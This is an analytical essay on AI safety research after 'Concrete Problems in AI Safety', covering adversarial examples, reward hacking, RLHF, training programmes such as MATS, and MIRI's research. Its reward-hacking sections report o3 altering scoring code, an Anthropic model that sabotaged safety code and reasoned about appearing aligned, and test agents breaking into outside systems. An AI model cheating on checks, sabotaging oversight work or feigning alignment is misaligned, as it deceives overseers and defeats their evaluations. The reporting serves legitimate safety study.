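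### Adversarial examples

The critics' case is strongest on robustness, meaning reliable behaviour on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. By 2014 researchers knew they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. A network that correctly labelled a panda might label the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers named such pictures adversarial examples, and hundreds of papers on attacks and defences followed.

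Most of them studied the same contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a correctly labelled image and may change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, often 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker wins if the network's label changes. The defender trains the network to resist these changes, and the defence is scored by the share of images the network still labels correctly under attack. Anybody can compare two defences by their scores, which makes the work about as easy to evaluate as research can be.

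In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly considered toy problems unrelated to any specific security concern. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can usually choose any picture that serves the purpose, and has no reason to keep it nearly identical to an innocent one. Ian Goodfellow, whose own papers had helped make adversarial examples popular, was a co-author.

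The defences didn't work very well even against the kinds of attack they were designed to stop. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the information that attackers normally use to find a successful change to the input. The researchers got round six of these completely and the other one partly. The good results first reported for the seven were therefore mainly evidence that they had been tested with weak attacks.

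Some researchers responded by proposing different tests. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown et al., 2018), which Christiano co-authored, proposed a contest where attackers could submit any image that people agreed was plainly a bird or plainly a bicycle. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a benchmark from common image corruptions such as blur, fog and electronic noise. But many others kept working on tiny pixel changes, where new results could be compared directly with earlier ones.

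Some of this work later proved useful. In 2023 Zou and colleagues adapted methods from this literature to find strings of characters that made chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. This threat is real, because people do try to get past chatbots' safeguards. The methods for finding attacks carried over to language models much better than the defences did.

The image papers also connect to the hard problems that they mostly left alone. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a designer may have to use a neural network to judge whether an agent has achieved an abstract goal, and that this network would have blind spots. An agent searching for high reward could find these blind spots even without a malicious attacker. The agent would not have to stay within 8 steps of a normal input either, so Gilmer's complaint about the rules applies here too.

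Research on adversarial examples is the clearest candidate for streetlighting among work on the five problems. Many researchers worked on a measurable version of the question, but the measure had little to do with either practical security or advanced AI. This is weaker evidence against safety funders, however, because adversarial examples were already popular with academic and company researchers when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and the subject would have filled conferences without philanthropic funding.

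### Reward hacking after ten years

Reward hacking is a harder case for the critics. Amodei and colleagues described several ways it can arise. A cleaning robot can see only part of the office, so its designer rewards it for seeing no messes, and it learns to close its eyes. If the designer notices that a cleaner office uses more bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot pours bleach down the drain. In the most worrying version, the agent tampers with whatever computes its reward. If a person computes it, the agent has a reason to coerce or harm them.

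"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the limits of each possible defence. Capping the reward rules out an enormous payoff but does nothing about a robot that closes its eyes. Several different rewards are harder to game than one, unless the same trick works on all of them. A designer can leave a loophole open on purpose and watch whether the agent uses it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and do something less obvious. The paper concludes that fully solving the problem seems very difficult. Wentworth's Carol gave up on nearly the same problem, sensor tampering, so the paper's inclusion of it in a list of practical research questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that the paper avoided whatever was hard.

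Reward hacking remains unsolved. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, for example by altering the code that measured its speed. The figure was under 1% on a larger set of more general software tasks. METR thought this was partly because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked the model whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, it answered no, so the cheating was more than a failure to understand the instructions.

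In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They took a model that had finished its initial training on text and gave it further documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a success signal so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to such tricks.

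As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point, its scores got worse on tests for misbehaviour that nobody had trained it to show. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project to detect reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and the detector it built was less effective than one from an ordinary model. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers included private reasoning about how to appear aligned while having other goals.

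Further training on people's ratings fixed only part of this. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training, but it stayed misaligned on tasks where it acted more independently. The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers' explanation was that a model that cheats when it has learned that cheating is forbidden also learns to act like a system that breaks rules in general.

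The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. The experiment therefore shows that learned cheating can lead to wider misalignment under those conditions, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens by accident. In 2026, though, AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, so harmful shortcuts were no longer confined to simulations.

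A problem that is still open after ten years and has turned out to be tied to deception and sabotage is poor evidence that work on accidents was easy or irrelevant. A critic can reply that the papers were easy even though the problem was hard. A researcher in 2018 could publish a simulated agent that covered its own camera, add a patch for that simulation, and learn nothing that would help with a language model in 2025. Many of the papers may have been like this. But the experiment that found the link to broader misalignment was also empirical and legible, and it needed models that did not exist in 2018, as the tractability defense would predict.

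People concerned with present harms have also criticized *Concrete Problems*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five definitions to real-world failures and looked for aspects of those failures that the original categories did not adequately address. These critics object that the robot and its vase are too far from AI systems already in use, whereas Wentworth objects that they are too close.

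### Learning from human ratings

Scalable oversight began as the question of what to do when good feedback is scarce. Ideally, a person would spend a few hours inspecting the office and then say how happy they were with the cleaning, but nobody can do this for each of the thousands of attempts a robot needs. Amodei and colleagues suggested using rare, careful judgements to learn which easily collected signals are reliable. The robot might discover that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the careful judgement well, and that looking for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well with even less effort. Hiding the mess under a rug would be a bad strategy, because visible dirt would then no longer predict the careful judgement.

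One suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to train a second model to predict the reward. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person sees two answers from an AI system and picks the better one. After many such choices, a separate network called a reward model learns to score each answer, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. The AI system is then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores replacing the person's choices, and usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

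The joint OpenAI and DeepMind project that Dewey had singled out in 2017 used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, without anyone having to define a backflip. This avoids the mistakes people make when they write down an objective, though a system can still learn merely to please its raters. The method also does not solve the hardest part of scalable oversight, since raters who can't judge a power grid's control software will reward software that looks sound even if it isn't.

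### Ngo's history of what followed

RLHF became the most commercially important result from the five problems. In *What just happened?*, a history published in August 2026, Ngo argues that this was a disaster for the idea of alignment research. Christiano and others had justified RLHF as a first step towards more ambitious methods, such as debate, that could let people supervise systems that outperform them. According to Ngo, researchers mostly never took the next step, and instead published a series of papers applying RLHF to ever larger language models. He thinks a far-sighted person interested only in more powerful AI would have done little differently in this work.

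Ngo's account follows the same people through three companies. At OpenAI, Amodei pressed for larger language models, arguing partly that people could give richer feedback to a model able to hold a real conversation. Schulman later worked on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet, and Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work because a model that could look things up might be more honest. A colleague from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, started its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on a version trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a helpful assistant as a way of tackling alignment directly, although no such assistant existed yet.

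ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo complains that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did roughly the reverse, using arguments loose enough to justify almost anything, and that hardly anyone held them to account. He includes himself in this criticism, saying he flinched from doubting powerful colleagues when he worked at OpenAI. He does not claim to know that ChatGPT and the money it attracted were bad for the world.

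Not everyone at OpenAI had accepted the arguments. A commenter who was on its reinforcement learning team at the time recalled telling the people involved that letting models look things up was obviously a bad way to make them honest.

### Christiano's defense

Christiano has defended his part in this by arguing, in a passage quoted in *What just happened?*, that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it simply to imitate good conversations, without RLHF. Ngo counters with OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained on human ratings, where RLHF had a large effect. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained by imitation.

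The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the smaller model was trained on ratings from the same sort of people who then judged it, so it had learned their particular tastes. When a commenter pressed him, Ngo accepted that this might greatly reduce the advantage. He still thought it suspicious that Christiano had published such a striking result and then left it out of an essay on the effects of RLHF.

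Christiano's other argument was that if people avoid RLHF, they will underestimate what AI systems can do, and progress will be faster and more abrupt when they find out. Researchers call this untapped potential an overhang. As a hypothetical example, suppose that getting from useful AI to dangerous AI takes 15 units of computing, and that the world's supply is 1 unit in the first year and doubles each year. If useful AI arrives at the start, dangerous AI follows four years later. If useful AI arrives two years late, the supply is already 4 units a year, and the gap shrinks to about 2.2 years. Dangerous AI is then delayed by only about two months, and society loses nearly half of the period in which it could study systems close to the dangerous kind.

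This assumes that releasing useful AI early doesn't affect the supply of computing. Suppose instead that the early release excites investors and the supply triples each year. Dangerous AI then arrives after about 3.1 years, more than a year sooner than if the release had been delayed. The stretch is still longer than 2.2 years, but society gained the extra time by losing time at the start.

| | Useful AI arrives | Dangerous AI arrives | Years between |
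|---|---|---|---|
| Early release, supply doubles yearly | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Release two years later, supply doubles yearly | 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Early release, supply triples yearly | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The commenters on Ngo's history divided along these lines. One defended Christiano by saying that the argument was always about how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level, never about when it gets there. But the same commenter conceded that impressive demonstrations could undermine the argument by attracting more investment in hardware. Ngo thinks this has happened, and that people who wanted to speed up the part they were working on tended to assume some other limit would hold. The disagreement depends on how much of the later investment was due to RLHF, which neither side has measured.

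### What would have happened otherwise

The most substantial reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight and so has a stake in the answer. Marks said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and ought to change course if they had made things worse, but he was not convinced that they had. He agreed that alignment work had made AI more commercially valuable, but thought this was nearly unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in an AI product are alignment faults. Things could also have gone worse, since current models mostly do not cause havoc, and they write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor.

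Marks also defended starting with the simple method. If somebody tried debate first and it appeared to work, nobody could tell whether the debate had helped or the benefit came just from having people rate the answers. This is a standard reason to test a simple method before a complicated one, and it answers the charge that Christiano should have skipped RLHF. It explains less well why so few people went on to more complicated methods.

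He also defended visible results as such. He argued that practical applications help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones, and that a field that relies on arguments alone is likely to fall for intellectual fads. Ngo replied that knowing whether a method works gives a researcher very little information, and that debate would reward study by people curious about it for its own sake. He compared such curiosity to Darwin's fascination with birds and beetles that others found ordinary.

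Other readers questioned how much difference the safety community had made. One thought it had brought powerful AI forward by two to four years at most, because organisations with no interest in safety were already scaling their models. Another argued that if everyone worried about catastrophe had stayed away, the companies would still exist, and the people running them would be less willing to discuss the danger. On the other side, a commenter used Wei Dai's argument about legible problems to say that companies will fix faults that hurt sales even without safety researchers, so a researcher who fixes them sooner gains little time and gives up years of thinking about the other problems.

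Yudkowsky's reaction to a follow-up paper, which used RLHF to train models to summarise text, is some evidence against the view that the work was plainly misguided. The researchers had predicted that the method would break down if a model was optimised too hard for the learned reward, and then measured how far the optimisation could go. Yudkowsky was happy with the paper and called this unprecedented at the time. When Ngo learned of Yudkowsky's reaction, he said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

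### Hard problem, easy version

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed scalable oversight in 2016. Critics use the full version of the problem, in which people can no longer judge the answers, as their main example of a hard problem. The version in which people can still judge the answers spread through the companies because it worked and it sold. The streetlight effect occurred within the problem, so a funder who checked only whether a project's topic was important would have missed it.

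Grant conditions had little to do with this. Companies paid for most of the work and profited from it. Open Philanthropy did give OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but mainly to gain influence over how the company was run, and the grant came with a seat on its board. The grant did not depend on the number of papers produced.

The critique applies more strongly to measurement. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, researchers who had tested a range of safety benchmarks reported that scores on about half of them rose closely in line with general ability, including benchmarks of how well a model matches human preferences. A funder who rewarded progress on these would have been paying largely for more capable models. The researchers wanted anyone proposing a safety benchmark to publish its correlation with general ability, which would take little effort and make an output-based funder's numbers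 considerably more informative.

Benchmarks can't measure work that someone decides not to do. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies complex systems of AI agents, recalled in the same discussion that the group spent part of a retreat in early 2023 on why language models needed space to think and how to make them better agents. He thought the ideas were easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote none of them up and went back to theory. It got almost no credit for that, and had trouble keeping people and raising money. Its funding grew in 2026, but Kulveit still thinks it is hard to give credit for restraint, and another commenter explained that this is because anyone can claim not to have done something.

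## Fellowships and training programmes

According to the training defense, a paper about a simulated vase may matter less than what its author learned by writing it. For this defense to hold, a student must first learn to do research on a problem that gives quick feedback, then stay in AI safety instead of taking another job. Years later, with more skill and perhaps a team, they must take on a harder question, such as how to supervise a system whose work nobody can check.

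Outsiders can check the first two steps fairly easily, because papers and supervisors' opinions give some idea of research skill, and a list of employers shows who stayed. The last step takes more work, because somebody has to compare what people studied at the start with what they studied years later and judge which was harder, a question on which critics and defenders disagree.

Good figures may not show that a programme made a difference. Suppose it trains 100 people, 80 stay in the field, and eight of those later move to a hard problem. If 60 of the 100 would have entered the field anyway, and six of those would have moved to a hard problem, the programme was responsible for only two of the eight moves. Estimating the 60 requires following similar people who never took part.

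### Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy chose its first seven AI fellows. It picked them, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects central to their research. Four more classes followed:

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate cost | Some topics at the start |
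|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | $1.2 million | Poker-playing AI; robots that learn safely |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | $2.3 million | Very large neural networks; learning what people want from irrational behaviour |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | $2.3 million | Cheaper training; answering questions that people can't |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1.3 million | Using language to interpret models; inferring human goals |
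| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1.8 million | Robustness benchmarks; aligning arbitrarily powerful systems |

The 2021 figures are uncertain. Open Philanthropy reported four people and $1 million for that class but listed five people. The table uses figures from Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants.

The terms were close to the patient funding that critics want. Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, a guide for applicants, offered $40,000 a year for living costs, $10,000 for research expenses, and tuition until the end of the fifth year of the doctorate. Many of the 2015 grants had been too small to pay for one student. Applicants sent a two-page research statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. Open Philanthropy told them that their motives and reasoning might matter more than their immediate plans. Fellows could change topic within AI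 at any time and take the money to another university.

Visible results probably still helped students win Open Philanthropy's fellowship. Four of the first 15 fellows had won best-paper awards at leading conferences. But Open Philanthropy put little pressure on fellows to publish.

The early fellows worked on a wide range of ordinary machine learning questions, and none of the seven profiles from 2018 mentions alignment or human values. At least six of the 11 profiles in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* describe trying to make AI systems follow human values, preferences or intentions. One of those fellows, Erik Jenner, wanted methods that would work for arbitrarily powerful systems.

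That is a real change, but it is a difference between groups of people. Open Philanthropy may have become more selective about topics, or students who already cared about alignment may have become easier to find. A defender could fairly count the increase in such students as a success for field building. But the change doesn't show that anyone who started on a tractable problem in 2018 had moved to a harder one by 2022. The fellowship's pages don't list its graduates' later jobs or research topics, and Open Philanthropy has paused the programme.

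### MATS and its alumni

MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, usually for about three months. Ryan Kidd, who took part in its small pilot and now helps run it, described the results in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. MATS sponsors the podcast, and its host has donated to MATS. Kidd counted 446 fellows by then. About three-quarters of each cohort stay on for another six months or more. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, with the latest scheduled for 28 September to 4 December 2026.

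MATS selects heavily on visible results. It advises applicants to build "visible evidence" of their skills, and Kidd's interviewer said that some tangible research output was in practice a requirement. One mentor, Neel Nanda, asks applicants to spend ten hours on an interpretability project and show him something interesting. This is a fairly direct test of whether someone can do the work, but it also favours people who can get a result in ten hours. Kidd said that graduates looking for jobs also need a strong piece of work with their name on it, as well as references from people whom employers trust.

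About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 got offers, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis posted outside the programme's own website. Applicants for experimental research were scored 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills such as communication. Mentors then ranked the strongest candidates.

The analysis contains a small example of the streetlight effect. In three earlier cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who would get in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the participants. This may be partly a statistical effect, because few people with low scores got in, so scores varied less among participants. Still, the analyst recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

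#### Who stayed

Kidd said that 80% of the 446 had found permanent work in AI safety, counting some who live on research grants. MATS's call for applicants applies the 80% figure more narrowly, only to people who finished before 2025. MATS also says that about 10% of alumni have co-founded safety start-ups, and that fellows have helped write more than 150 papers.

These figures offer some support for the second step of the training defense, but MATS collected them itself and published no comparison group. In 2023 MATS asked scholars what they might have done that summer without the programme, allowing several answers. Half chose independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% a job at a technology company. Many were evidently already trying to enter the field.

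Kidd has argued that the fair comparison is with junior researchers who win a grant, move to a city where safety researchers work and hope to find a mentor. He also pointed out that MATS turns away many very capable people. This makes a better comparison possible, between applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed. Chance probably decided many of these close calls, since application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts that the 2026 analysis tested.

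The most detailed survey of alumni, which MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 replies. According to the same unsigned analysis, successful people were more likely to answer, so the results should be treated as an upper limit. Respondents most often said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference got 75 mentions between them. The programme may therefore work partly by certifying and introducing people who could already do research, which is useful to employers but is different from training.

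Published breakdowns give more detail on where alumni work than on what they study. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant among its projects. It now has tracks in experimental research, theory, policy, technical governance and computing infrastructure.

### What employers asked for

In early 2024 MATS staff set out to learn what kinds of researchers the field needed. yams, Jones and colleagues carried out 31 interviews for "Talent needs of technical AI safety teams", with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, among others. They sorted technical researchers into three types:

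- **Connectors** turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of experimental research. Kidd's examples are Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris.
- **Iterators** develop an existing line of research through experiments. They need good judgement about what to try next, so the term covers more than engineers.
- **Amplifiers** manage people and projects, with enough research experience to be useful.

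Employers mostly wanted iterators. Organisations of about 10 to 30 people most needed amplifiers, and Kidd expects demand for them to grow as AI systems take over more of the coding. Hardly anyone was hiring connectors. Kidd said this was because good connectors are already well known and often run their own organisations.

A connector is not quite the conceptual researcher that critics have in mind, since connectors also need to run experiments. But the category matters to the streetlight critique because it separates starting a research direction from extending one. Organisations hire people to continue their existing work. If nobody has yet worked out how to approach a hard problem, no team is working on it and no one is hiring for it. A survey of hiring needs is therefore a poor guide to what research the field lacks, though it is a good guide to which trainees will find jobs.

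MATS seems to produce the people employers ask for. It reported that mentors assessed 56 scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort and thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16% could found a new research organisation. The mentors were guessing about their own students, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the gap between 77% and 16% is what one would expect from a programme that mainly trains iterators.

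### Wentworth's case for recruiting physicists

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the streetlighting. He believes university effective altruism clubs had been the main way into alignment for several years. In his view, they brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who, like Alice and Carol in his stories, lacked the technical depth to find anywhere to start on the hard problems.

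He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc (a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate). He doesn't insist on the qualification and has only an undergraduate degree. But he thinks doctorates in almost every other technical subject, including machine learning, give people less general skill. He has tried training newcomers and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, three months at MATS could prepare someone for a job without preparing them for the problems he cares about. He also wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that they don't pick up its habits.

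His evidence is mainly his own experience, including at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference where he met people who seemed to be making progress. One reviewer replied that the ILIAD crowd was divided about him, and that he was wrong about several checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS scholars. The reviewer gave no figures. Another reviewer found the point about recruitment insightful.

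The published figures support each side a little. In summer 2023, 88% of MATS scholars had at least a bachelor's degree, 13% had a doctorate and 10% were studying for one. By Kidd's count in January 2026, about 15% of fellows had doctorates, 20% had no bachelor's degree, and the median age was 27. So a typical fellow is several years older than the undergraduates Wentworth describes and has passed a demanding selection process, but most fellows have not spent as long in technical study as a physics postdoc. The figures don't show what fellows studied, where they studied, or whether a student club recruited them, so they can't settle his claim.

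Kidd partly agreed with Wentworth about preparation. He said fellows with previous research experience do much better on average, and that many people should finish a bachelor's degree and a doctorate before looking for a safety job.

The Open Philanthropy fellowship is some evidence against Wentworth's emphasis on ability. Everyone in it was a doctoral student or about to become one, and the first class included Noam Brown, who helped build the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. Few in that class started on anything resembling a hard problem. They had plenty of technical skill, so their advisers, their interests and the available projects must have mattered too. Wentworth could answer that most were studying machine learning, one of the subjects he discounts. To test his proposal properly, a funder would have to pay physicists and equally experienced researchers from other fields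 to work on the same hard problems, then compare their progress.

### Whether anyone moved to harder problems

Kidd named three MATS alumni who had started new research directions, and guessed that there were dozens more. Jesse Hoogland now works at Timaeus and Paul Riechers at Simplex, both research organisations that came out of the programme. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Kidd included "to some extent", works on tests for deception. These are the best examples for the training defense. But Kidd also put Hobbhahn among the exceptional people whom the programme should mainly avoid hindering, so he may have needed the introductions more than the practice.

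Ethan Perez did not need to start with an easier topic before working on a hard problem. In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, his stated aim was to develop systems that could answer questions people can't, which is already close to the hard version of scalable oversight. He now leads Anthropic's group of mentors at MATS, and Kidd classes him as an iterator. His career helps defenders in a different way, by showing that someone can study a hard problem through experiments from the start.

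Chris Maddison's early career suggests the opposite. As a fellow in 2018, he studied mathematical tools for training large models. By 2020 he was supervising another fellow, Dami Choi, who wanted to make neural network training faster, more reliable and easier to interpret. He had succeeded in his own specialty and was training someone else in it. But two years is a short time, and one student's project is weak evidence of everything her supervisor was working on.

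Dan Hendrycks's career is harder to classify. He helped build the benchmark of blurred and foggy images, became a fellow in 2020 and now directs the Center for AI Safety. Some people would see this as a move from an easy technical problem to the largest questions in the field, while others would see it as a move from one kind of visible work to another.

These careers are very weak evidence because they come from a list of people who are already well known. Someone who left interpretability for a hard problem and made no progress in three years would not be on the list, because they would have no organisation or famous paper to their name. Someone who kept writing solid papers on their first topic might be missing too. Without a count of everyone who started, nobody can say how common either path is. MATS staff thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars in a cohort accounted for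 most of its impact. If so, the fact that 80% stayed in the field could be nearly irrelevant, and the training defense would depend on a few people who might have succeeded without the training.

A researcher could learn much more from existing records. MATS has a public database of its fellows' papers, and most researchers list their later work online. For everyone in the 2022 and 2023 cohorts, judges with opposing views of the field could compare the person's first project with their latest and say which was closer to a hard problem. The judges would often disagree, but any shift they agreed on would be better evidence than a list of famous alumni.

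So far, there is much stronger evidence that trainees stay in the field than that they move on to harder questions. Trainees who have become good at extending an existing line of research can also find jobs doing more of it, which gives them a reason not to move on.

Many in the field may no longer expect trainees to solve the hard problems themselves. Kidd said that most of the money and people in AI safety now support a plan to build AI systems that speed up alignment research by doing much of the difficult work. If the plan succeeds, a large supply of people who can run experiments and check an AI's results may be what the field needs. Opponents of the plan think that any system capable of solving the hard problems would already be dangerous, and they would want many more people working on those problems without waiting for AI help.

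## What happened when money went to conceptual work

According to the tractability defense, funders lost little by not funding work on the hard problems, because nobody yet knew how to make progress on them. If so, donors who paid for conceptual work should have got little for their money. Two cases offer a partial test. MIRI had several years of generous funding after 2017 and spent much of it on research that outsiders never saw. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit Paul Christiano had founded in 2021, offered cash prizes for ideas about a single hard problem and judged the ideas without any experiments.

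### MIRI's money after 2017

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Between 2019 and 2023 it spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year, with the peak in 2020, according to its year-end update (MIRI, 2024). That comes to between $29 million and $36 million in total. Longterm Wiki, which compiles figures from other sources, describes a grant of about $7.7 million in April 2020 as Open Philanthropy's largest to MIRI up to then. It also puts MIRI's 2021 revenue at $25.6 million, which included a cryptocurrency gift from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

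Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, more than a year after MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research private. This timing counts against the critics' claim that funders paid only for visible results.

MIRI found researchers harder to get than money. It aimed to hire ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by the time of its 2018 fundraiser. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained that until recently only an unusual sort of mathematician could speed up the work. He hoped that good engineers could also contribute to the research directions MIRI began in 2017.

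Nearly all modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers in a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. Engineers can run this procedure without understanding what the finished network does inside. MIRI wanted a replacement that was just as widely applicable but produced systems whose reasoning people could follow. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, mostly in the programming language Haskell, so this conceptual work involved a good deal of engineering. It was different from MIRI's agent foundations work, which continued alongside it and had produced the papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

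Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As a child he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. Later mathematicians worked out which operations make sense, and an ordinary student can now learn the answer. Soares thought concepts such as "optimization" were about as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700.

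This sort of progress is very hard for a funder to see. Soares complained that AI had no venue where researchers could report that they had been confused about something and were now a little less confused.

### Research that stayed private

MIRI's policy was to keep results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them, partly because publishing them might help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this danger with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 is given as a range from about 1.97 to 2.03. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it would be safe. Probability theory also began as a way of reasoning clearly, but it became central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results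 would turn out like interval arithmetic or like probability theory.

He also thought secrecy helped people think. Several MIRI researchers, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. They said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. This is only their own impression, but Soares also described how much effort people spend worrying about how their work will look to others, and the policy removed almost all of that pressure. Few researchers have been better protected from the incentives that critics of output-based funding criticize.

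Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism from researchers elsewhere. He thought these drawbacks would be substantial, but MIRI could accept them partly because money had become less scarce.

He justified holding back half-formed ideas by comparing them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who had good intuitions about electricity but could not put them into equations. Most scientists could safely ignore Faraday and wait for James Clerk Maxwell's short mathematical version. But Maxwell could not have written his equations without reading Faraday, so the comparison also counts against the policy.

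### "Largely failed"

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the part of the new research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others began exploring other ideas.

Soares did not know why the work had failed. He listed three possible reasons: MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also said that MIRI had given up partly because the work was too slow for the time he thought remained before advanced AI arrived. A mathematician with 50 years might have continued after the same results, and Soares said that he and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory.

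MIRI did publish some work in 2020. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" concerns how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered, a difficulty that any system smaller than the world it is part of will face. MIRI considered these its most interesting public results that year, but warned that its public work was not representative of its work as a whole.

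In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the best hope was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further than MIRI's official position. They believed that people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before attempting technical alignment at all. This is close to the strongest possible version of the tractability defense, and the people who held it had spent longest on the problem.

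Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, added a dissent to its update. She argued that research was still the organisation's greatest strength in the medium to long term and that it should hire more people to do experiments.

Donors kept giving to MIRI, but by then most of them were paying for something other than conceptual work. MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million to support its efforts to raise the alarm about superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). According to MIRI, it received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported larger gifts.

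### Explanations for the failure

Some people think the research was bound to fail because intelligence is too messy for a neat theory. One commentator compared MIRI in the 2010s to Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by writing down facts and rules. Most academics had stopped taking Cyc seriously years earlier. Another commentator doubted that a physics-like theory of intelligence was possible, and expected any such theory to depend on wildly unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

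Ngo, who now works on agent foundations himself, replied that someone could have said the same about motion before Newton or about living things before Darwin. He conceded that some fields really are messy, but said it is hard for people working in a field to tell whether it is messy or only seems so because nobody understands it.

A milder version of this explanation is that the theory may have to wait for the technology. People had working steam engines for over a century before there was a science of thermodynamics, so perhaps the science of aligned minds has to wait until there are such minds to study. But another participant in the same discussion pointed out that James Watt's improved engine depended on earlier research into heat by his friend Joseph Black, so theory and engineering helped each other.

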